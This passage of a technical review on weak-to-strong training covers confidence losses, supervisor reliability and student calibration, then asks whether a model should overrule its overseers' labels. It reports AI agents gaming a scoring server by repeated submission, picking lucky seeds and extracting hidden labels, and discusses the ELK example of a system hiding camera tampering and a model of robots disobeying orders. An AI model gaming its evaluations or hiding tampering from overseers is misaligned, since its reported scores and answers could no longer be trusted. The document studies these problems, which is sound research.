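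The test closest to OpenAI's set-up used an image model pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and then trained on an older classifier's labels. The supervisor scored 80.36% and the ceiling model 83.53%. The PGR was 0.62 with plain distillation, 0.64 with the fixed confidence loss and 0.68 with the adaptive one. Results also varied less with the adaptive loss's settings than with the fixed loss's α.

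The adaptive loss did worse on language tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes six comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter student, and the adaptive loss fell below the fixed loss in four of them. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions, the adaptive loss had a PGR of 0.03, against 0.27 for the fixed loss. The printed formula may explain this, because it gives the student's predictions the least weight when a strong student confidently contradicts a tiny supervisor, and the original loss was meant to preserve those disagreements.

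If the student is overconfident, this weight is fairly safe. A confidently wrong answer gets a small β, so the weak label can correct it, but a confidently right answer also gets a small β. The weight also ignores the supervisor's confidence. Only the supervisor's top class enters β, so weak labels of 0.49 and 0.01 produce the same value.

### The supervisor's confidence

The researchers behind *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* leave the student's confidence out of the decision. Their confidence-adaptive cross-entropy looks at each weak label w and switches between two losses:

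- reversed cross-entropy if |w − 0.5| < c
- ordinary cross-entropy otherwise

They set the cutoff c before training so that a chosen share of the labels, between 5% and 30%, counts as uncertain. With more than two classes, they measure the supervisor's confidence by the entropy of its prediction instead.

The switch matters most when the supervisor is nearly undecided. With a weak label of 0.45, ordinary cross-entropy pushes a student at 0.9 down with a strength of 0.45, while the reversed loss pushes it down with a strength of only 0.018. With a weak label of 0.2, the supervisor would usually count as confident, and the student would get the full downward push of 0.7 from naive finetuning. The method therefore protects the student's disagreements when the supervisor is unsure, which is about where a low fixed α protects them.

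The table gives average accuracy over several pairs of models for each task. The last column is for an older loss that adds the ordinary and reversed versions in the same proportions for every example.

| Task | Ordinary cross-entropy | Original confidence loss | Switching loss | Fixed mix of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies (GPT-2 models) | 94.13% | 94.24% | 94.61% | 94.51% |
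| Helpful replies (GPT-2 models) | 67.26% | 67.34% | 67.37% | 67.72% |
| Product reviews (Qwen models) | 95.93% | 96.40% | 96.77% | 96.63% |
| ImageNet photographs | 64.19% | 64.88% | 65.87% | 65.07% |

The switching loss beat the original confidence loss by 0.03 to 1 point. On the helpful replies, the gap is about one question in the 4,000-question test set, far too small to be meaningful. The fixed mix did better on those replies in every pairing, so deciding separately for each label did not clearly help. Nearly all of the ImageNet gain comes from one of two students, which reached 70.03% compared with 68.06%.

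The researchers tried the original loss with warm-ups lasting 20%, 50% and 100% of training, and they report only the best result. They say the warm-up needs careful tuning, but their figures do not show how much a poor choice reduces accuracy. In their notation, the weight that changes during the warm-up applies to the weak label. If that weight rises, the student would start by learning from its own predictions and end by learning from the supervisor's, the reverse of OpenAI's schedule. This may be a mistake in the notation.

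They also argue from theory that lowering the entropy of the student's predictions helps, because this entropy appears in their upper bound on the student's error. But the bound also subtracts the reversed cross-entropy between the two models, which contains the same entropy. The entropy cancels, leaving minus the divergence between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Lower entropy therefore tightens the bound only if it increases this divergence and the residual term ε does not grow to match.

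Uniform overconfidence or hesitancy in the supervisor does little harm to the switching loss, because the cutoff depends only on how the labels rank by confidence. The reversed loss is also robust to uniform hesitancy. When the researchers moved every weak label close to 0.5, students trained with the reversed loss kept their accuracy, while students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse. But if the supervisor is confident in its wrong answers on long questions, the switching loss applies ordinary cross-entropy to those labels, and the student trains on them at full strength.

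### Agreement among several supervisors

A single supervisor's confidence may be a poor guide to its errors, so *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* uses up to five supervisors and has the student output how firm its prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, the student produces two positive numbers, e₁ for the amount of evidence for "yes" and e₀ for "no". Its probability of "yes" is e₁ / (e₁ + e₀). The pairs (4, 1) and (40, 10) both give 80%, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. The two numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of that probability.

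When a supervisor answers "yes", the first part of the loss is

log(e₁ + e₀) − log e₁

This is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, in another form. The second part makes the difference. It penalizes any evidence for the answer that the label contradicts. In the standard form of this method, if e is that evidence, the penalty in a yes-or-no task works out to

log e − (e − 1)/e

which is zero at e = 1 and grows with e.

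If two supervisors answer "yes" and one answers "no", the cross-entropy part averages 0.69 for both (4, 1) and (40, 10). The penalty averages 0.21 for (4, 1) and 1.84 for (40, 10), so the student learns to output little evidence where its supervisors disagree.

The confidence term works as in the original loss, except that the evidence-based loss replaces cross-entropy. Each supervisor's weight is fixed across the dataset, so trust varies from question to question only with the amount of evidence.

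The tests used supervisors of roughly one billion parameters and students of about seven billion. The two tasks were SciQ, a set of yes-or-no science questions, and slot filling, in which a model reads a command to a home assistant and writes out details such as a restaurant's name. The table shows the PGR with five supervisors.

| Task | Method | Without the confidence term | With the confidence term |
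|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Weighted sum of five cross-entropy losses | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Science questions | Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Slot filling | Weighted sum of five cross-entropy losses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Slot filling | Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The Bayesian loss had no advantage on science questions without the confidence term. Adding the term gave it a gain of 0.07 over the plain sum, or about 13 more correct answers out of 1,000. The researchers report that it beat the plain sum with all three random seeds.

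The same experiments test the original confidence loss with one supervisor at a time. On science questions it raised the PGR for all five supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17, which is among the more consistent results on open models. On slot filling it lowered the PGR for four of the five, although the results varied widely between runs. In slot filling the student generates text, choosing each token from thousands, and hardening every choice may reinforce the phrasing it already tends to use. The Bayesian version slightly raised the PGR on slot filling, but the gain is well within the variation between runs.

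Agreement between supervisors is misleading when they share mistakes. The researchers found that pairs of supervisors gave the same answer on about 75% of the science questions and took this as a sign that their errors complement each other. But the supervisors were right about 71% of the time, and two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only 59% of questions. The higher agreement suggests that the supervisors shared many errors. The loss counts five copies of the same mistake as five pieces of evidence, so the student would become confidently wrong.

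### A classifier for what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* drops the weak label altogether on questions the student probably knows. The student gets a second output layer that estimates P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, the researchers had the student answer school science questions from a dataset called ARC, compared its answers with the correct ones, and taught the new layer to predict which it would get right. They then assigned the training labels on the target task by this rule:

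- if P(IK) is above 0.8, the label is the student's own answer
- otherwise, the label is 0.9 × the weak label + 0.1 × the average label of similar questions in the batch

The second case borrows the cluster assumption, because the average gives more weight to questions whose internal representations lie closer.

In one training example, the question is whether antigens on red blood cells determine "blood type". The classifier gave it a P(IK) of 99.6%, so the student would train on its own answer instead of the weak label. In another, "respiratory sacs" is the proposed name for the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles, and the P(IK) was 12.7%. If the weak label there were 0.3 and similar questions averaged 0.8, the target would be 0.35. Smoothing adjusts the label only slightly, so the method acts much like an α that is either 1 or close to 0.

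The table shows the PGR on three language datasets with the same 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Supervisor and task | Naive finetuning | Fixed confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
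| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training beat the fixed loss in all six cases, by an average of 0.13. This is the largest and most consistent measured gain of any of these variants over the original loss, but two things probably inflate it. The researchers built on OpenAI's published code with its default settings, so the fixed loss may have run with the abrupt jump in α instead of a gradual warm-up. Selective training also uses correct labels from ARC, which the other methods don't use.

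To test how much those extra labels matter, the researchers ran a control with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor in which they trained the P(IK) layer as usual but kept the weak label on every question. PGR averaged 0.42 over the three tasks, compared with 0.38 for the fixed loss and 0.52 for the full method. Roughly a third of the full method's gain over the fixed loss therefore came from training on a related task with correct labels, and the rest came from the choice of labels and the smoothing.

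The method depends on the classifier working on tasks where nobody has correct labels, so the researchers tested how well its scores separated the questions the student could answer from those it could not. They used AUROC (also called ROC AUC), where 50% is chance. A classifier trained only on ARC scored 89% on SciQ, about 80% on CosmosQA and 79% on BoolQ, but only 64% on harder commonsense puzzles and 48% on grade-school mathematics. The researchers call this a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties, though the classifier did no better than chance on mathematics.

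They tried selective training only on the three tasks where the classifier worked. On a task like the mathematics one, selective training would replace weak labels at random. If the supervisor were right on 70% of questions and the student on 50%, replacing a random 30% of the supervisor's labels with the student's would lower the share of correct labels from 70% to 64% before smoothing. Even a classifier that ranks questions well can lower label quality if its scores are too high, because many of the student's wrong answers would then pass the 0.8 cutoff.

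Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also train a predictor on labelled data from another dataset, but they use it to score the supervisor's answers and discard doubtful ones instead of replacing them. Its scores, too, became less reliable when the task format changed.

### A search by AI agents

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to design such methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They had isolated workspaces but shared findings through a forum and a common store of code. Their main task was to train a student to pick the better of two chat replies, using only a small model's labels. The agents had no correct labels, but they submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR on held-out questions, including some from different benchmarks.

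The two researchers tuned earlier methods for comparison, including naive finetuning, training on the confident weak labels, drawing labels from the strong model alone, and training the strong model to write critiques for the supervisor. The best reached a PGR of 0.23. They do not list the fixed confidence loss among these methods, so the gap between 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 does not measure a gain over that loss. Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, and two of these set how much to rely on the student and the supervisor in ways directly relevant to the confidence loss.

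The first, with a PGR of 0.78, applies Bayes' rule to each question:

P(answer | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is the strong model's preference between the two replies before training. The method prompts the model to choose between them, using three wordings and both orders, and measures how strongly it favors each reply. The preceding factor is the supervisor's reliability on questions of this kind. The method estimates it from the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's preference, and whether the supervisor and the strong model agree.

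Suppose the strong model gives "yes" 0.8 and the supervisor says "no". If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such questions, the posterior for "yes" is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and the student keeps its answer. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the posterior falls to 0.17. If it is right half the time, its label carries no information and the posterior stays at 0.8. OpenAI's product loss does the same multiplication but takes the supervisor's stated probability at face value, whereas the agents' method estimates how much the label is worth.

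The student trains on slightly softened posteriors. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and repeats the cycle twice, without using ground-truth labels at any stage. It estimates reliability by finding the error rates that make the observed weak labels most likely given the strong model's predictions, so when the strong model is confidently wrong, the method attributes the disagreement to supervisor error.

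For example, suppose the strong model wrongly gives "yes" 0.9 on a group of similar questions, and the supervisor correctly says "no" on 80% of them. Let a be the estimated chance that the supervisor says "yes" when "yes" is right, and b the chance that it says "yes" when "no" is right. To match the data, the estimates must satisfy

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.2

Since b lies between 0 and 1, a can be at most 0.22. Under this estimate, the supervisor misses at least 78% of the true "yes" answers, and the posterior for "yes" is at least 0.875 even when the supervisor labels a question "no". In practice the method uses the same parameters for all questions, so data from other groups would make these estimates less extreme.

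The second method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches for parameters that raise the symmetry score described earlier, which rewards a student for being confident and picking the same reply in both orders. Before this search, it trains a probe without labels on the strong model's activations and compares the probe's answers with the supervisor's. An example gets a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences if the answers agree, and almost no weight if they disagree. The student then makes one pass over a sample drawn according to these weights.

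In the search, the method adds a small random change δ to the student's parameters θ, then subtracts the same change, and computes the average score of each version on 200 unlabelled examples. With F₊ and F₋ for the two scores, σ for the size of the changes and η for the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + η (F₊ − F₋) δ / (2σ)

Over many steps, the search favours changes that raise the average score. The score rules out a preference for one position but not for the longer reply, which is still longer after the swap. The confidence loss keeps some weight on the weak labels throughout training, but nothing in this search ties the student to them. What the student comes to prefer therefore depends almost entirely on the single pass before the search. If that pass taught it to favour length, the search would make it favour length more confidently.

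Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical solutions and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The highest-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They submitted as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became tuning data. Some trained many students with different random seeds, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out correct labels from the scoring server by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them,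 since some models were right more often. Wen and colleagues had not anticipated any of these tricks, and found that limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of preferences for helpful chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the model's initial predictions, which were too uncertain to correct many labels. If the strong model assigns "yes" a probability of only 0.52 and a supervisor with 70% accuracy says "no", the posterior is 0.32, nearly the same as the 0.30 from the weak label alone, so the student learns from little more than its supervisor's labels. They suspect that they elicited the model's predictions poorly by asking only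 for a one-token choice between the replies, and they suggest letting it reason before it answers.

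## What the loss does to the student's confidence estimates

The confidence loss rounds the student's own probabilities to 0 or 1 and trains the student toward the results, which teaches it to be more certain. This can raise the student's accuracy but make its probabilities less useful for judging how far to trust an answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

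### Expected calibration error

In a yes-or-no task, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it prefers. A "yes" probability of 0.9 and one of 0.1 both count as 90% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test questions into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

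Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 points. The model is overconfident on the 60 questions and underconfident on the 40, but the two errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the ECE of one confidence signal fell from 0.050 with 15 bins to 0.034 with 10, on the same 842 questions. Small samples also inflate ECE. If a bin holds 25 questions and the model is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy typically misses 80% by about 6 points, even when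 the model's confidence is exactly right. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) therefore compares each ECE with the score a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on the same number of examples. In its worked example, two of four groups of predictions had ECEs within the range expected by chance.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that gives every answer on a balanced yes-or-no test a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the study of 842 questions, models' stated confidence had a lower ECE than the agreement between ten repeated answers, but was only about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was lower largely because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%.

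### A floor under the student's confidence

The mixed target limits how uncertain a student can be. The following calculation is not in the paper by Burns and colleagues. If the student favours "yes", its hardened prediction is 1 and the target is α + (1 − α)w. The weak label w is at least 0, so the target is at least α. If the student favours "no", the target is at most 1 − α. When α = 0.75, a student that fits its target exactly is therefore at least 75% confident in the answer it favours on every question, even if the supervisor is certain of the opposite.

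The table shows the final probability of "yes" for a student that starts out favouring "yes", with a fixed α and a threshold of 0.5. An entry below 0.5 means that the student has switched to the supervisor's "no".

| Weak label | Naive finetuning | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
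| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With α = 0.75, a weak label of 0.6 that agrees with the student becomes a target of 0.9. If the student matches that target but is right on 70% of such questions, its confidence is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so a supervisor that gave a label of 0.6 was usually right about six times in ten. At α = 0.75, if the student favours "yes", the loss maps the supervisor's probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, to targets between 0.75 and 1. The target doesn't depend on how strongly the student favours "yes", so a student that starts at 0.51 and one that starts at 0.99 get the same target if their weak labels are the same.

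Real students may not reach this floor. They see each training question only twice, and what matters is their confidence on new questions, which may be lower than on the training questions.

The loss can also improve calibration, because naive finetuning can leave a student underconfident. In the earlier example of a supervisor that gets a random 30% of questions wrong, the student learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. It is always right but only 70% confident, a gap of 30 points. With α = 0.75, its average target for the right answer is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.925, and the gap shrinks to 7.5 points.

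The effect is mixed when the errors are less convenient. In an earlier example, the student agreed with its supervisor on 73 of 100 questions and was right on 57 of them. It was right on 24 of the 27 where they disagreed. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of the 100 and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.6. At α = 0.75, the student's target confidence is 90% where the two models agree, but its accuracy there is only 78%. Where they disagree, its target is 85% and its accuracy is 89%. The ECE is about 10 points, and the student is more confident where it agrees with the supervisor, even though it is less often right there.

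### A bound on the student's calibration error

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's calibration to its supervisor's. For yes-or-no tasks, their theorem amounts to

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

D is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Naive finetuning minimizes D. The theorem assumes that the classifier's output layer gives every class a probability above zero, but it doesn't assume that the student is accurate.

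According to the theorem, a student that copies its supervisor closely will be about as well or as badly calibrated as the supervisor, while a student that departs from it may be better or worse calibrated. The limit is loose, since a divergence of only 0.01 allows their calibration to differ by 10 points. If the weak labels are all 0.6 and the student gives 0.9, the divergence is about 0.31 and the allowed difference is about 52 points, so the theorem barely limits the calibration of a student trained with the confidence loss.

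The inequality as printed also fails in some cases. Suppose half of the answers are "yes" and the supervisor gives every question a 0.5 probability of "yes", so its ECE is zero. The student gives 0.51 when the answer is "yes" and 0.49 when it is "no". It is always right but only 51% confident, so its ECE is 49 points. The divergence is about 0.0002, so under the inequality the two ECEs should differ by at most 1.4 points. The inequality fails because calibration depends on which questions share a confidence level, and a tiny change in the probabilities can regroup them completely.

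A weaker version does hold. The gap between a model's average probability of "yes" and the true share of "yes" answers can differ between the student and the supervisor by at most the square-root term.

The experiments show a tendency that fits the theorem. Yao, Yang and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, to judge which of two chatbot replies was more harmless. They used 4,000 reply pairs with correct labels, another 4,000 with weak labels and 4,000 more for testing, and trained with the KL divergence alone. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off in which a larger supervisor may be easier to match but less well calibrated.

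They then trained the students for more passes over the weak labels from the smallest model in each family. Those supervisors had an ECE of 0.049 (Pythia) and 0.042 (GPT-2). The students' accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Closer imitation improved calibration and reduced accuracy. The confidence loss pushes students away from imitation, so it could plausibly worsen calibration and raise accuracy, but these experiments did not include it.

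There seems to be no direct evidence of how the loss affects the student's confidence estimates. Studies that compare the loss with naive finetuning report accuracy, performance gap recovered or ROC AUC, and none appears to report ECE with and without the loss. ROC AUC doesn't measure calibration, because inflating every confidence in the same way leaves it unchanged.

The papers on adaptive weights also do not report calibration. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* also compares the losses on accuracy. Measuring the calibration of students trained with the confidence loss would take little compute, since *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* trained small GPT-2 models with that loss on the same kind of harmlessness data that Yao, Yang and colleagues used to measure ECE.

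### Who relies on the student's confidence

Some users need a model to abstain when it is unsure. If an application withholds every answer with less than 70% confidence, it will never withhold one from a student that has reached the 75% floor, however often the student is wrong. A developer could raise the cutoff, but choosing a new one requires knowing how often the student is right at each level of confidence.

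A process that sends doubtful cases to people has the same problem. With the 70% cutoff, the student in the example above would handle all 100 questions itself and make 19 mistakes. Sending a fixed share of cases, such as the least confident quarter, avoids the cutoff but depends on the confidence ranking. In this example, the student is least confident when it disagrees with its supervisor, and it is right in 89% of those cases. Reviewers would therefore check the more reliable answers and miss most of the errors.

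Inflated confidence can also mislead a second round of training that treats it as a measure of reliability. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, have a small model label pairs of replies and give each label a weight when they train a larger model:

weight = 2 × (probability of the preferred reply − 0.5)

A probability of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.2, and a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8. If a confidence loss had raised a label's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the label would count four times as much without being any more accurate.

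Afzali and colleagues' weighting worked well in their experiments, where the labelling models had between 125 million and half a billion parameters and learned from human comparisons. Larger models trained on only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence did better than those trained on all the weak labels or on human labels. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1 and follows the margin between the two replies, but these properties do not guarantee calibration. The gains suggest that the small models' confidence was informative, but the confidence of a student trained with the confidence loss might be less so.

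Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size carries a similar risk, because each student becomes the supervisor of the next. Suppose a student trained with the confidence loss gives "no" a probability of 0.9 on questions where it is right 70% of the time. On one of these questions, a larger model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and trains with the product loss, which treats both probabilities as calibrated. The target for "yes" is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31, so training pushes the larger model toward "no". If the student had given "no" a calibrated probability of 0.7, the target for "yes" would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63, which still favors the larger model's answer.

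### Changing the training

Lowering α lowers the floor. A weak label of 0.6 gives a target of 0.68 at α = 0.2, compared with 0.90 at α = 0.75. But the student then adopts more weak labels it would otherwise have disagreed with, including wrong ones, which may reduce accuracy.

A developer could instead soften the hardened prediction, for example by replacing 1 and 0 with 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 0.75, the floor falls from 75% to 60%, and a weak label of 0.6 gives a target of 0.75. The student keeps its disagreements with the weak labels because the target stays on the student's side of one half. The right amount of softening depends on how often the student is right, which the developer does not know. Using the student's exact probability as a fixed target would remove the floor but, like soft bootstrapping, would amount to naive finetuning.

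The Bregman analysis trained an ensemble of weak supervisors on separate parts of the labelled data and averaged their predictions. On product reviews, students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test cross-entropy than students with one supervisor. This is encouraging because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but a lower value can come from better accuracy as well as better calibration. Better weak labels also have a limited effect under the confidence loss, since at α = 0.75 they make up only a quarter of the target.

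Averaging several students' probabilities could directly lower the inflated ones. If three students give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63. This helps only on questions where the students disagree, and students that share a pretrained model and a supervisor may often make the same mistakes.

### Rescaling the probabilities afterwards

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. For example, a prediction of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and dividing that by a temperature of 2.6 gives 0.85, or a probability of 0.7. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

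Temperature scaling divides each logit by a positive number. This never changes the logit's sign, so the yes-or-no answers and the accuracy stay the same. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a reason to reject the confidence loss when only the answer matters, as in OpenAI's accuracy comparisons. A developer who can choose the right temperature may also be able to get reasonable probabilities while keeping the loss's accuracy.

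Developers normally choose the temperature by trying different values on held-out questions and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy to the correct answers. In weak-to-strong training, the held-out labels come from the supervisor, so this procedure would fit the student's confidence to how well it matches the supervisor. The student in the running example is right on 81% of questions, but the supervisor's average probability for the student's answer is only 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 ≈ 0.55. A temperature chosen on the weak labels would therefore lower the student's confidence to about 55%, leaving it badly underconfident. Even with correct labels, temperature scaling could not fix how this student ranks questions by confidence, because it doesn't change their order.

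*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better calibrated model as a reference instead of correct labels. The method checks whether the two models' probabilities on unlabelled questions contradict each other. In the running example, the supervisor is calibrated at 60%, and the two models agree on 73% of questions. The student is 90% confident in the shared answers, and where the models differ it gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 15%. If the student's probabilities were right, the supervisor would be right on 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 70% of questions, not 60%, so the two models cannot both be well calibrated.

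The method then makes the smallest change to the student's probabilities that removes the contradiction. If squared distance measures the size of the change, the method lowers the probability of the supervisor's answer by about 10 points on every question. The calculation below applies the method to the running example and does not come from the paper.

| Student's answer | Questions | Share right | Confidence after the loss | Confidence after the correction |
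|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the supervisor's | 73 | 78% | 90% | 80% |
| Different from the supervisor's | 27 | 89% | 85% | 95% |

The ECE falls from about 10 points to about 3, and the student is now more confident where it is more often right. The example is unusually neat because one can tell exactly from the student's confidence whether it agrees with the supervisor. Kong and colleagues prove that a strict improvement is possible in the worst case only when the two models contradict each other in this way. After learning the correction, the method no longer needs the reference model's predictions.

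In the experiments, the strong model was the chat version of an eight-billion-parameter model and the reference was its base version, which is usually less accurate but better calibrated. Across three model families and three common multiple-choice benchmarks, the method cut the chat models' ECE by over 40% and preserved their accuracy. The paper also describes two other approaches that use the base version. One sets the temperature according to how often the two versions agree, and the other uses the base version to estimate confidence in the chat version's answers.

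The correction depends on the reference being roughly calibrated. If the supervisor in the example gave its answers 60% confidence but was right on 70% of the questions, the method would make the same change, even though the student's confidence was consistent with the supervisor's true accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that weak labels were typically well calibrated, which makes the method promising for their setup, but their supervisors had trained on correct labels from the same datasets. Human overseers often give only a yes or a no, without a confidence level. A developer could use the overseers' overall accuracy as the reference instead, but estimating it would also require correct labels.

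## Should a model be trained to overrule its overseers' labels?

In OpenAI's experiments, a student's disagreement with its labels carried no risk, because the researchers had the correct answers. If the labels came from people, a disagreement might mean that the model is right and the label is wrong, or that the model has learned a goal its overseers don't share.

### Departing from a label, objecting and disobeying

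A student departs from a label when its prediction differs from that label during training, with no person involved. A model objects when it tells someone that a label or instruction is wrong but leaves the decision to them. It disobeys when it takes the decision away from that person by acting against an instruction.

The confidence loss trains a student only to depart from its overseers' labels. The students in OpenAI's language experiments were classifiers with two outputs, so they had no way to argue or refuse. No study of the loss appears to test whether students trained with it later object or disobey more often.

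Training a student to overrule its overseers' labels could indirectly lead to behaviour they oppose, depending on what the developer builds with the student. Burns and colleagues describe two uses for a student that has learned, say, to judge whether a plan is safe. In the more ambitious one, the student becomes a reward model, and the developer trains a second model to produce whatever the student scores highly. If the student approves a kind of plan that its overseers would reject, the second model learns to propose such plans. In the other use, people consult the student as an oracle, one question at a time, and can accept or ignore its answer when they disagree with it.

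Published principles for deployed models make about the same distinction. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets a model voice disagreement with the people it works for and decline tasks it considers seriously wrong, but asks it not to deceive them or resist correction. OpenAI's Model Spec encourages a model to raise concerns when a request looks mistaken and then, in ordinary cases, leave the decision to the person. Both documents describe how a finished model should treat people, so a developer could follow them and still train a classifier to disagree with bad labels.

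### The human simulator

The case for departing from labels is that an overseer with better information might have given a different label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences let the diamond disappear but tamper with the camera so that the video still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so it holds the information that people would need to reject the plan.

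The developers could train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the cases that people understand, and they hope the reporter also answers honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, but when the camera shows a diamond that is gone, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

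If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the labels equally well. Any labelling mistake favours the simulator, which copies it.

The confidence loss reduces the simulator's advantage without removing it. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the label is a definite "no", and α = 0.75. A translator that answers "yes" can keep its answer, but its loss is 0.56 even when it matches its target exactly, while a simulator that answers "no" can reach zero loss. The confidence loss helps a student that already reports what it knows keep doing so, but it does nothing to turn a simulator into a translator. This may be why the confidence loss achieved so little when OpenAI's researchers wrote the weak label into the prompt.

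Researchers have also looked for ways to favour the translator when the labels contain no mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. However, a reporter could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would vary without revealing any more of what the system knows. Confidence has the same weakness, because a simulator can be as sure of what a person would answer as a translator is of the truth.

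### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much a system could gain by not following people literally. In its model, a person orders an action at each step, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. Each action has measurable features, such as speed and cost, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights, and the robot must infer them from the orders. Both aim for the highest value under the person's weights.

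The person sometimes orders the wrong action, and does so more often when the difference is small:

probability of ordering an action ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

The number β measures how error-prone the person is. Suppose one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other. At β = 2, the person orders the better one 73% of the time, so a robot that always obeys loses 0.27 × 2 ≈ 0.54 per order on average. A robot that has learned the weights from many earlier orders can choose the better action every time and avoid that loss. At β = 4, the person is right only 62% of the time, and the second robot can gain about 0.76 per order over the one that always obeys.

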